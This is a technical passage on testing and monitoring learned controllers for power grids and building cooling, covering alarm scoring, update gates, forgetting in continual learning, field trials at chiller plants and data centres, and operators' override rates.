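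Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe the rules and results. Each controller ran 24 one-week scenarios, and its total score was

score = 0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating-cost score

A scenario without a failure earned an alarm score of 100, and a failure without a valid warning earned −200. A warning was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and 35 minutes was ideal because it gave an operator time to study the problem. For a warning L minutes ahead, the published formula is

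alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − L| / 25) × F

where F is 1 if the warning named the right one of three areas of the grid and 0.67 if it didn't. The individual scores in the paper fit a squared timing term, (|35 − L| / 25)², better than this linear one.

Each alarm also used one unit of an attention budget, which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the budget as a way to avoid overactive agents.

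| Result | Winner | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed, out of 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Operating-cost score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

A controller that completed 16 scenarios without giving a warning would have an alarm score of 0, so the warnings did improve the scores. They were also imprecise. The winner raised about 83 alarms (0.63 a day over about 132 days of scenarios), but only five of its failures had a valid warning. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, raised when the controller was in trouble but then recovered. If the squared timing term is right, only one of the nine valid warnings was for the right area. In the winner's three failures without a valid warning, the best-timed alarm came ten minutes before the failure,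 which was too late.

Marot and colleagues then tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios with a program that never acts, but in only 10 with a more capable controller. After they extended the rule to simulate the loss of further lines, the figures rose to 21 and 13. The capable controller cleared many of the overloads that triggered alarms, so alarms used up the budget when no failure was coming. Overloads therefore predict failure less well when the controller is better at clearing them, and an operator can't assume that a signal tested on one controller will work on its successor.

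They suggested training an alarm instead of writing rules for it. Lehna and colleagues later trained a classifier to recognise grid states 5, 15 or 25 minutes before a failure, and it distinguished these from surviving states with 87 percent accuracy. But it gave states 25 minutes before a failure an average survival probability of 38 percent. Sixteen of its 30 most informative inputs measured how long a line had already been overloaded, which operators can see for themselves. Half of the test states came shortly before a failure. Such states are rare in service, so false alarms would be far more common relative to true ones.

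### Checking a signal against real losses

A proxy signal needs to be checked against lost performance, because a detector can recognise unusual inputs very well and still be of little use as a warning. In an invented test, 200 of 1,000 simulated days have unusual inputs. A detector flags 190 of these and 40 of the other 800, so it catches 95 percent of the unusual days with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The analyst then checks on which days the controller fell below its required performance, to see whether the detector flagged them.

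| | Performance too low | Performance sufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 208 | 230 |
| No alarm | 28 | 742 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector missed 28 of the 50 bad days and raised an alarm on 22 percent of the good ones. Without the detector, an operator would estimate the risk of a bad day at 5 percent. An alarm raises that estimate to 9.6 percent, and no alarm lowers it to 3.6 percent. Few operators would change a decision because of that difference.

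To fill in such a table, testers have to define "too low" beforehand and measure performance separately from the signal. They also need to include harmless changes, since harmful ones alone can't reveal false alarms. If the system advises an operator, testers should calculate what its recommended action would have done, because the operator may have corrected it. The alarm also has to come early enough to be useful, as in the contest. A more complicated detector ought to beat a simple rule based on the highest line loading.

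In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) applied much of this approach to driverless cars. They trained a monitor to predict the measured accuracy of a system that detects vehicles and pedestrians, using separate datasets for the detection system, the monitor and the test. They measured how many periods of poor accuracy the monitor found when it raised false alarms in 5 percent of the good periods. A grid operator could train and test a monitor the same way, using separate sets of simulated weeks.

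In live operation, staff usually investigate alarms but not quiet days, so the operator learns only about the top row of the table. Random audits, like those in Manoharan's method, can fill in the bottom row. In the invented example, the operator would need to check 81 randomly chosen quiet days for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad day. Retraining can change the controller's mistakes and which days raise an alarm, so the audits would have to start again after it.

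## Repeated tests of systems that keep learning

If the grid advisor retrains every Sunday night, the policy that passed its tests at the end of March leaves service within a week. By the end of June, the advisor has gone through 13 more policies, and each needs its own evidence of robustness.

If an operator compares each new version of a system only with the previous one, small losses can add up unnoticed over frequent updates. Suppose the operator accepts a new version if its score is at most half a point below its predecessor's. After 20 updates, the system could score ten points lower than the version engineers originally validated, even though every update passed the comparison. Live change-detection tests have the same weakness if their reference period moves forward with each update. To detect a slow decline, the operator also has to compare every version with the original or with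 a fixed requirement.

### How actions shape the next training data

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They give four reasons why conditions change after deployment: outside causes such as wear and seasons, new goals, unforeseen situations, and the system's own actions. For example, when the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, the driver ends up in another part of town, which changes the matches available for the next passengers.

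On a grid, the advisor's own actions can create the feedback loops that the AI Act requires developers to mitigate. Suppose two switching plans relieve the same overload, and plan A earns an average reward of 8 while plan B earns 10. The advisor tries each plan three times, happens to try B in bad weather, and estimates its reward at 7. From then on it always recommends A. A year later, the log contains 500 records of A but still only three of B, so the estimate for B hasn't changed. Performance has been steady, so nothing has triggered an alarm.

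Counting the records for each action in each training set would reveal the problem. Choosing at random between plans that both pass the security checks would correct it and help with off-policy evaluation.

### What an update gains and loses

Testers can run every version on the same sets of conditions to see what an update has changed. R_{k,i} is the score of version k on set i. In this invented example, version 1 of the advisor has learned from a winter, and version 2 has also learned from the following summer. The required score is 90.

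| | Winter test | Summer test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 94 | 80 | 87 |
| Version 2 | 88 | 96 | 92 |

The average has risen by five points, but version 2 no longer meets the requirement in winter. Live monitoring in August would show only the improvement, and the loss would appear in December, when demand is high.

Backward transfer measures such losses. If the system learns T sets of conditions one after another, and version i is the one that has just learned conditions i, then

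BWT = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ (R_{T,i} − R_{i,i}), summed over i = 1 to T − 1

Here the value is 88 − 94 = −6. A negative value means the system has forgotten something. With more than two sets of conditions, a gain on one can hide a loss on another, so testers should also report the largest single loss.

Regret compares the policies that ran with the best ones that could have run. If J_t(π) is the expected performance of policy π in period t, and π_t is the policy in service then, two common forms are

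regret against the best fixed policy = max_π Σ J_t(π) − Σ J_t(π_t)

regret against the best changing policy = Σ max_π J_t(π) − Σ J_t(π_t)

Suppose version 2 runs unchanged for the next year and the only alternative is version 1. Version 2 scores 88 in winter and 96 in summer, a total of 184, while version 1 would score 174, so the regret against the best fixed policy is zero. But using version 1 in winter and version 2 in summer would score 94 + 96 = 190, so the regret against the best changing policy is 6.

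The operator of a live plant has to use a simulator or logs to estimate how the alternatives would have performed. Behdin and colleagues recommend a variant of regret called deviation regret, which evaluates a system on the situations it actually encounters. They also warn against relying on long-run average reward where some failures are irreversible. The destruction of a transformer on a power grid would be an example of such a failure.

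Testers can also measure how much behaviour changes between versions, using n recorded grid states:

C = (number of states in which the two versions recommend different actions) / n

Comparing the two versions' recommendations state by state can reveal changes that a comparison of action frequencies misses. If both versions recommend plan A in 20 of 1,000 states, but never in the same ones, the frequencies are identical, yet C, the share of states in which the recommendations differ, is 4 percent. A high C isn't a fault in itself, but testers can examine the states that changed, and operators can be warned that familiar situations may now produce unfamiliar advice.

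### How much learning systems forget

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) tests three learning algorithms on parking a simulated car in four layouts that differ only in the angle of the spaces. Each algorithm trained on one layout after another, for 500,000 steps on each. Two of them lost most of their skill at the first layout soon after training moved on to the second. The third, which stores its last million steps and keeps learning from them, kept its skill at the first layout until about step 1.25 million, by which time new data were replacing the records of that layout.

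When the researchers mixed the four layouts during training, each algorithm did about as well as it had on each layout alone. The networks were therefore large enough to learn all four layouts, and the forgetting came from the order of the data.

Storing old records is easier on a grid than in many other settings. An advisor that acts every five minutes takes more than nine years to fill a store of a million steps, whereas a controller that acts every second fills it in under 12 days. But nine-year-old records may no longer match the grid. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026), a learned model of power flows, mixes a random sample of stored scenarios with new ones when it adapts.

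Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, needs no stored records. It adds a penalty for changing the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks:

training loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its value after the earlier training, F_i is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the parking task, the penalty improved backward transfer from −0.904 to −0.764 at best, on a success rate that runs from 0 to 1, so most of the earlier skill was still lost. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that reports of success against forgetting usually come from comparatively simple tasks outside reinforcement learning. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody has yet quantified how forgetting depends on how similar the tasks are. An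 operator therefore can't use the difference between summer and winter weather to predict how much of its winter skill a system will lose by learning through the summer.

Forgetting isn't always harmful, as He, Uhrweiller and Sick (2026), in *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting*, found with real data. They forecast the output or demand of 95 generators, consumers and groups of consumers in a regional grid over 23 months. Each model first trained on 104 days of data, then updated itself over about 570 days whenever enough unusual readings had accumulated. The last 31 days served as the test. To measure forgetting, He and colleagues compared the final model's error on the first 104 days with the original model's:

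forgetting ratio = max(0, final error on old data / original error on old data − 1)

| Model | Error in the test month, as a share of capacity | Forgetting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after 104 days | 0.165 | – |
| Updated with a random sample of old records | 0.159 | 1.08 |
| Updated with artificial "old" records from a generative model | 0.152 | 0.34 |
| Updated with the weight penalty | 0.140 | 2.06 |
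| Updated with the weight penalty and some familiar recent records | 0.135 | 2.08 |
| Trained once on all data before the test month | 0.142 | – |

The two models with the weight penalty had about three times the original error on old data but the lowest errors in the test month. He et al. suggest that the relation between weather and power had changed, making old knowledge partly out of date. The result could differ in another month, particularly one that resembled the first 104 days.

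The forgetting ratio can also overstate forgetting. It reached 91 in another part of the same models, which compresses the weather inputs, largely because the original error was only about 0.005. The original model was trained on most of the old data, so the ratio measures how well a model retains what it learned about particular days, not how well it would handle new days of the same kind.

### A repair can be a second disturbance

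A system that learns during a fault may adapt to the fault. Rimawi (2025), in *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied this in an industrial robot that learns to sort objects on a conveyor belt. When the robot is unsure, it asks a person and learns from the answer. Rimawi measured performance live as the share of recent objects that the robot classified without help:

autonomy ratio = unaided classifications among the last n / n

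With n = 5, the ratio fell when Rimawi switched off the light and recovered as the person taught the robot to work in the dark. When the light came back on, performance fell again because the classifier had adapted to darkness. The robot worked unaided 79 percent of the time before the disruption, 53 percent during it and 49 percent afterwards.

In another run, a program chose the robot's recovery actions. After long training in the dark, the robot never recovered, even with the light on. Other programs did better. In 100 simulated repetitions for each method, the disrupted period lasted 138 steps on average without outside support and 115 with support from a reinforcement-learning program. The real experiments are weaker evidence because Rimawi ran only one for each method. The autonomy ratio also counts wrong classifications if the robot was confident about them, so a robot that was often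 wrong could still score 100 percent if it was always confident.

The same thing could happen on a grid. If a current sensor reads 5 percent low for three months, the advisor may learn to compensate. When a technician replaces the sensor, the correct readings will differ from those the advisor has adapted to. An operator should therefore treat a repair as a perturbation, and test both the latest version of the advisor and the last version from before the fault on corrected readings.

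### An update gate

An update gate is a fixed series of checks between training and service. Suppose version 40 of the advisor is in service and version 41 is the candidate to replace it.

1. *Candidate version.* Engineers train version 41 while version 40 continues to run. They store the policy together with its training data, code and settings, so that they can rebuild it later. In *RLOps*, Li and colleagues add that a simulator needs its own version record, including the scenario and the random seeds.
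2. *Fixed regression set.* Version 41 runs the same 200 simulated days as every version before it, including winter peaks, sunny weekends, line outages and past incidents. It must reach the required score in each group, not just on average.
3. *Recent data.* It then runs on last month's conditions, in a simulator that includes the latest changes to the grid. The draft from ISO/IEC also calls for testing on both old and new data.
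4. *Limited release.* Version 41 advises on one region, or alternates with version 40, while the operator watches overloads and other measures of service.
5. *Rollback.* If service falls below a limit set beforehand, version 40 or a simpler controller takes over.

The limited release can catch crashes and large failures, but probably not small losses. In the earlier example of alternating controllers, it took almost five months to detect a difference of 10 minutes of overload a day, whereas with weekly updates each version is in limited release for only a few days.

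Rolling back from version 41 to version 40 restores the earlier policy but doesn't reverse version 41's effects on the plant. If version 41 emptied a battery, the battery is still empty after the rollback. Version 41's bad decisions also stay in the log, and version 42 may learn the same fault if it trains on those records without correcting for them. Version 40 may itself be out of date by the time the operator restores it, for instance because a new line has opened, so the operator has to keep testing it as well as the current version.

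The rejection rate and the rollback rate show how the gate is working. If the gate rejects 8 of 50 candidates, the rejection rate is 16 percent. If the operator later withdraws 3 of the 42 released versions, the rollback rate is about 7 percent, though this includes only the failures that somebody noticed. A rising rejection rate can mean that training has become unstable or that the tests have become stricter. A rejection rate of zero may mean that every candidate was good or that the tests are too easy. To tell these apart, engineers can submit a deliberately damaged version and check whether the gate rejects it.

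### How a test set wears out

Each time engineers use the regression set to choose between versions, it becomes a less reliable measure of performance. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true score of 90, and the random choice of test days shifts each measured score by about one point. If these shifts are independent, the highest measured score will be about 92.2 on average. An operator who keeps the top-scoring candidate records a gain of 2.2 points although nothing has improved. Similar versions tend to make the same mistakes on the same days, which makes this false gain smaller.

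Repairs based on the test results can make the gap between performance on the test days and performance on other days much larger. If engineers look at the days that version 41 failed and adjust the training until version 42 passes them, the advisor may eventually handle the 200 test days well and other winter days no better than before. The same can happen accidentally if the stored records that the system learns from include test days.

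A second, sealed test set that engineers open only once or twice a year can measure the damage from reusing the regular set. If the advisor scores 95 on the regular set and 91 on the sealed one, and earlier versions scored the same on both, the four-point gap is probably due to reuse. The operator can also replace part of the regular set every season, and keep scores comparable by running the old and new versions of the advisor on the set from before and after the change. Past incidents are harder to replace because each happened only once. They should stay in the set as a minimum check, but passing them is weak evidence of how the advisor will handle future incidents.

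In a simulator, testers can generate new episodes for every update. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence took about 3,000 clean episodes for one version. To keep the total risk of a wrong approval at 5 percent over 52 weekly updates, each update needs

n = ln(0.05 / 52) / ln 0.999 ≈ 6,900

clean episodes. The number per update little more than doubles, but over a year the operator has to run about 360,000 episodes.

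### Should a deployed system keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems that still receive a trustworthy reward after deployment, in an environment too complex to master beforehand. A frozen policy there gets steadily worse until somebody retrains it, then recovers and starts to decline again. A system that keeps learning could avoid these losses.

They illustrate this with a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A policy that kept learning stayed close to the best possible performance, while copies of it frozen every 30,000 steps got worse as friction grew. Without rust, the later frozen copies did as well as the learner. The experiment couldn't reveal forgetting, because rust only ever increased and the learner never needed its old skills again. Forgetting matters on a power grid, where winter conditions return every year.

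An older study has the same limitation. *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) simulated an aircraft with six fuel tanks whose pumps and valves deteriorated. The controller opened and closed valves to keep the aircraft balanced. It learned from both the simulated aircraft and a model of the aircraft that the software kept updating. Over 20 trials, its average reward did not fall as the damage grew. But the study compared the controller only with keeping all valves open or all closed. It did not test a frozen learned policy, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from continued learning.

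The commercial evidence comes from much larger systems. According to Behdin and colleagues, Lyft's matching system, which kept learning while in use from 2021, brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Cursor, a programming tool that updates its code suggestions every 1.5 to 2 hours, showed 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The paper does not compare these gains with those from the same policies retrained every month. Cursor also handles over 400 million requests a day, and most bad suggestions waste only a few seconds of a programmer's time. A grid advisor that acts every five minutes would need about 3,800 years to make as many decisions as Cursor handles in a day, and one bad decision could cut off power to a town.

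The main reason to freeze a policy between updates is that engineers can test the exact policy that will run. Any proof about the policy also stays valid as long as its weights don't change and the proof's assumptions hold. Li and colleagues add that learning during operation requires exploration, which is risky, and that several systems learning at once make each other's environment unstable. The experiments on forgetting also favour retraining on a mixture of old and new data. In the forecasting study, the model trained once on all earlier data had an error of 0.142, close to the best continually updated model's 0.135 and clearly below the 0.165 of the model frozen after 104 days.

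Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't safe either, because the world changes around it. The forecasting results support them, but only against a policy that nobody retrains. They accept that periodic retraining is also a form of continual learning, and object mainly that people, rather than the system, decide when to retrain. In critical infrastructure, a human decision is an advantage because it leaves time for the gate. The reward also may not be trustworthy enough for automatic updates, since a faulty sensor can corrupt it. Behdin and colleagues recommend fallback policies, but they also advise treating saved policies as "evolving rather than versioned", which would make it hard to know what to roll back to.

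How often to retrain depends on how fast performance falls. If the advisor scores 94 after each retraining and then loses one point a month, retraining every two months keeps the average score at 93 and the lowest at 92. Continual learning would have to raise that average by more than one point to justify the extra testing. If the score fell by a point a day, retraining every two months would be far too infrequent.

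A system can also keep learning without acting on what it learns, like the successor to the hotel's cooling controller. A grid advisor could do the same and enter service only after passing the gate. It would then be too slow to adapt during a storm, so its response to storms would have to come from earlier training.

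## Records from working plants and control rooms

Some of the most detailed public accounts of learned control in working plants come from cooling systems. A bad decision there usually wastes energy or makes people uncomfortable, and a conventional controller can take over within minutes, so operators risk less than they would on a power grid.

Google reported in 2016 that recommendations from neural networks had cut its cooling energy by 40 percent. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics later faulted the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a later controller that learned a linear model of a large data centre through random but safe exploration. The controller used the model to set fan speeds and water valves.

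### Two chiller plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account of trials on two chiller plants, which make cold water to cool buildings. One plant served a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes the controller chose settings such as water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers. It acted directly on the plant, except that hand-written rules decided how many chillers ran. All the figures come from the developers, DeepMind and Google, and from Trane, which supplied the building management system.

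Luo and colleagues, who work at DeepMind and Google, write that their algorithm is similar to the one that controls cooling in Google's data centres. Given where they work, this is fairly good evidence of how the data-centre controller works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still doesn't count those data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because it requires a public primary source that establishes this. Luo and colleagues also give no measurements from the data centres, so outsiders can't check the savings there.

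The controller had to stay within 59 limits on its actions, and the software could guarantee that it did. Another 24 limits, such as a maximum water temperature, applied to later readings, which the software could only predict. It added a safety margin to each prediction, based on how much the predictions of ten networks differed. The plant returned to Trane's rule-based controller if a reading exceeded its limit by too much or if no permitted action remained. Either side could also switch the learned controller off by hand, and then only Trane could switch it back on. During the trials, staff looked for missing or implausible sensor readings and regularly compared the controller's decisions with those of the rule-based one.

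This system learned continually, retraining every day on all data up to that day. At 5 percent of steps, it deliberately tried an action that looked promising but whose outcome was uncertain. The main check that an update had to pass was a set of tests of whether the model had learned known relationships, such as that two chillers should use more energy than one when the building needs little cooling.

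The team needed these tests because an early model predicted energy use well while ignoring the controller's actions. The model had been trained on records of a rule-based controller that almost always acted the same way. The team sometimes accepted a larger prediction error to get a model that responded correctly to actions. At these plants, choosing the model with the smallest error could have produced a worse controller. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely connecting prediction accuracy to energy savings.

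### What alternating days can even out

To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned and rule-based controllers at each plant for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. They discarded the first two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and building load, and compared the controllers only within each group.

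An invented example shows why the sorting matters. The table gives the average power use of a plant under each controller.

| | Mild hours | Hot hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based controller | 200 kW | 400 kW |
| Learned controller | 180 kW | 390 kW |

Suppose 70 percent of the learned controller's hours happen to be mild, but only 50 percent of the rule-based controller's. The learned controller then averages 243 kW and the rule-based controller 300 kW, an apparent saving of 19 percent. With mild and hot hours weighted equally for both, the averages are 285 and 300 kW, and the saving is 5 percent.

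The saving still depends on the season. In the example, it is 7.5 percent if 80 percent of hours are mild and 3.3 percent if 20 percent are. The real controller also saved more in cool weather and at low load. Luo and colleagues ran the trials between the warm and cool seasons, and argue that the varied weather makes the results more likely to hold all year. But their own breakdown suggests that the saving would have been smaller in high summer.

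Discarding two hours removes only the effects that fade quickly. If an effect of the previous controller fades with a time constant of one hour, about 14 percent of it remains after two hours. With a time constant of ten hours, which is plausible for a heavy concrete building, 82 percent remains, so a controller could still score better by leaving the building warm for the next one. Alternating by the week would reduce the number of handovers, but three months contain only 13 weeks, so a single heat wave could decide the result.

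### Savings of 9 and 13 percent

The learned controller used 9 percent less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and it exceeded the limits on readings about as often. Luo and colleagues give no margin of error. If daily energy use still varied by about 10 percent after the sorting, and days were independent, 46 days with each controller would give a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 13 percent for the 9 percent saving. The difference between the two sites could then be due to chance.

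The measured saving also depends on how analysts count the hours after a fallback. Suppose the learned controller is assigned 1,000 hours. It saves 10 percent in 900 of them and hands control back in the other 100, which are hot and use twice as much energy per hour. The saving is 10 percent over the hours it controlled but 8.2 percent over all the assigned hours, which is the figure an operator would see on the energy bill.

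The savings grew during at least one of the trials. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller learned from more data, that software repairs helped, or that autumn weather left more room for improvement. They could not separate these causes because testing each change would have meant running two versions side by side for long enough to cover varied weather. The team kept improving the system throughout the three months of measurement, so an operator who installed the final version and left it alone might get a different saving.

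The savings also depended on the controller used for comparison. Staff tuned the rule-based controller before the trials, so the savings would probably be larger at an average plant. A harder test would use model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the building, as the baseline. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) makes this comparison in homes.

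Repairing a sensor could disturb a real plant if the controller has learned to compensate for the sensor's error. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so the controller successfully learned to request 47°F to get water at the permitted 45°F. If the chiller's sensor were corrected, the same request would produce water 2°F too warm. The data from the plants include a sudden jump after such a correction.

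### Savings that move next door

Many trials cover only part of a building. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, show how misleading this can be. If a new controller lets one heated room cool down, warmth flows in from the neighbouring rooms, whose heating then has to work harder. With slowly changing energy prices and two zones, the error is

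overestimate / true saving = α₁₂ / α₁₀

Here α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the controlled zone and the rest of the building, and α₁₀ measures how easily it passes between that zone and the outdoors. If a room has no contact with the outdoors, α₁₀ is zero and none of the apparent saving is real.

A controller that operates only part of a building can appear to save more than it does if savings are measured only in that part. In a simulated building during a real five-day cold spell, a controller operating a quarter of the floor area cut heating costs there by $1.83, or 18 percent. Costs in the other three quarters rose by $1.21, so the whole building saved $0.62. Of 80 published field trials in commercial buildings, only 34 controlled the whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring zones. A grid advisor could also appear to perform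 better than it does if analysts judged it on one region's lines while it pushed power onto a neighbour's.

A more recent trial in a Chinese data centre may have a similar weakness. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 percent from the trial. In 2024 the learned controller set the fan speeds and water valves of up to 11 cooling units in each of two server rooms. It ran for more than 2,000 hours in total, and its developers report no violations of the temperature limits. They measured the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' energy use. This ratio leaves out the plant that chills the water, and the controller tended to slow the fans while opening the water valves slightly wider. The chillers may therefore have used more energy, offsetting some of the saving.

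The timing of the comparisons is another concern. With all cooling units under learned control, the ratio in one room fell from about 4.4 to 3.4 percent, but the higher figure comes from parts of two days in May and the lower one from a single day in November. In the longest comparison, the learned controller ran for two weeks in June and the conventional one for the next two weeks. The developers compared hours with similar server load, but because there was only one switch, any other change between the two periods could be mistaken for an effect of the controller.

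### Simulated emergencies on real equipment

TD World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026) describes a different kind of test at a data centre in London. Over several days, software managed a cluster of 96 graphics processors through more than 200 simulated grid events. It cut demand by up to 40 percent, and in one scenario by about 30 percent within 30 seconds, without interrupting key computing tasks. These figures come from National Grid, which ran the trial, and its partners, including the software's vendor. TD World doesn't say whether the software learns.

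The design is still useful because the testers sent false signals about the grid to real equipment and measured a real response, with no danger to electricity customers. However, a maximum cut of 40 percent doesn't show how reliable the response was. If the software had met its target in all 200 events, and the events were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1.5 percent per event. Calculating the actual bound requires the number of missed targets, which TD World doesn't report.

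### Eight operators and a congestion tool

Records from control rooms mostly describe how people experienced an advisory tool rather than how it affected the grid. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions, TenneT's switching tool, the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It covers only eight substations, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). Although GridOptions doesn't learn, the operators who use it must judge plans that a computer produced, as they would with a tool that does.

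*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with the tool's entire user group of eight senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance. Three of them later worked freely on broader tasks while the researchers recorded what they did. Those three also rated usability and workload.

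| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the 11 tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help, two asked about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. The reported spread of 6.1 points in task success is hard to explain, because if a flawless run scores 100, four flawless runs and an average of 90 imply a standard deviation of at least 10.

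The study is good evidence that trained operators can navigate the tool. Its evidence on workload and usability is weaker, because two of the three operators who rated them were chosen for their excellent results in the first round. The study also didn't compare the tool with the operators' usual way of working, so it doesn't show whether the tool makes their decisions faster or better.

Most importantly, the tasks never included poor advice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that GridOptions makes operators less likely to rely on the computer too much or too little, because it presents evidence for and against several plans rather than one recommendation to accept or reject. That is plausible, but testing it would require giving operators plans with hidden faults and counting how many they noticed. They list this as a subject for further tests, along with heavy workload and recovery from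 mistakes.

Published evidence from later control-room trials is scarce. CORDIS lists the study among the AI4REALNET project's publications, but lists no later trial with operators in a control room. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis from TU Delft, reports that the deployed tools still only provide context and recommendations.

Historical data can't fill this gap. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) tests a newer optimiser on detailed grid models from two European operators. Each test covers a single moment on one past day, and the results changed vastly when the researchers chose another moment. An operator would need results from many hours of real use to know what such a tool usually achieves.

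### When fewer overrides are bad news

Once an advisor is in use, the control room's software can easily count how often operators accept or override its recommendations. A falling override rate can mean that the recommendations are improving or that operators have stopped checking them. In an invented example, an advisor makes 100 recommendations a month. An operator who checks a recommendation always recognises a bad one and accepts every good one.

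| | January | June, if the advisor improved | June, if operators check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Recommendations checked | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Overrides | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad recommendations carried out | 0 | 0 | 8 |

In both versions of June, operators override 2 percent of the recommendations and accept the rest. The difference would appear only in the outcomes, and it might take months to appear if most bad recommendations do no harm in calm weather.

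The GridOptions study contains a small example of the same ambiguity. The last two steps in its recorded sequence are to open the substation drawing and look at the exact switching actions. Viebahn and colleagues report that operators sometimes skipped both because they already knew the actions. Skipping them is sensible if the plan is familiar and correct, but would be dangerous if the tool had proposed a familiar plan with one wrong switch. A test without faulty plans can't show whether an operator would notice the error.

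Control rooms can collect better evidence. Software can record whether the operator opened the relevant details before accepting a plan. In a training simulator, instructors can insert recommendations they know are bad, and operators who check only a fifth of the advice will miss most of them. Engineers can also review a random sample of accepted recommendations afterwards. In the example, a sample of 30 of the 98 accepted recommendations has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the eight bad ones.

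A high override rate is also ambiguous, because operators may reject a good plan when it arrives too late, when they know about maintenance that isn't in the advisor's data, or when they distrust the software. If a tool offers several plans, analysts first have to define acceptance. If choosing any plan on the list counts, the acceptance rate may be close to 100 percent even when operators always pick the plan they would have used anyway.

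Fallback rates also mix different causes. At the two chiller plants, control could return to the rule-based controller because of a violated limit, a software bug, contradictory limits or an engineer's unease. Only some of these indicate a weakness in the learned policy. The limits also changed during the trials. Some were too tight for either controller to meet, so the team worked with Trane to correct them. Looser limits can reduce fallbacks even if the controller has not improved, so reports of fallback rates should include the limits in force and the reason for each fallback.

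### What the public records leave out

Companies publish some of the problems they encounter. Luo and colleagues describe faulty sensors, contradictory limits and a model that failed to account for its own actions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* mentions a field study in which performance degraded as conditions changed. But neither includes a log of failures, with dates, causes and durations, that another operator could use to estimate a failure rate.

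Companies may never publish their unsuccessful trials. Suppose 20 companies test a controller that saves nothing, and chance shifts each measured result by about 5 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 results would show a saving of about 9 percent. If only that company publishes, the controller will appear to work. Nobody outside the companies knows how many trials went unpublished, so selective publication could explain a few of the published savings or none of them.

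The published series are also short. The trials at the chiller plants lasted three months each, and the 2,000 hours in the Chinese data centre amount to about 12 weeks, spread over a year. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore treats the chiller trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Equipment ages over months to years, so none of these trials could show whether a controller keeps performing well through a whole cycle of wear, cleaning and replacement. Google has used AI in its cooling for much longer, but a single percentage from 2016 doesn't show how performance changed from year to year.

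The trials also lack a common indicator. They report total plant energy, the energy used by cooling units relative to servers, the largest cut in demand, or operators' ratings. None of these can be converted into another, and none measures how far performance falls under a specified disturbance. The London trial comes closest to doing so because its testers chose the events.

The chiller plant trials show that a continually learning controller can run real equipment when a conventional controller is ready to take over and a failure would do little harm beyond a warm afternoon. None of the trials described here put such a system in charge of anything whose failure would quickly endanger people, and none took place in water treatment, district heating or a telecom network.
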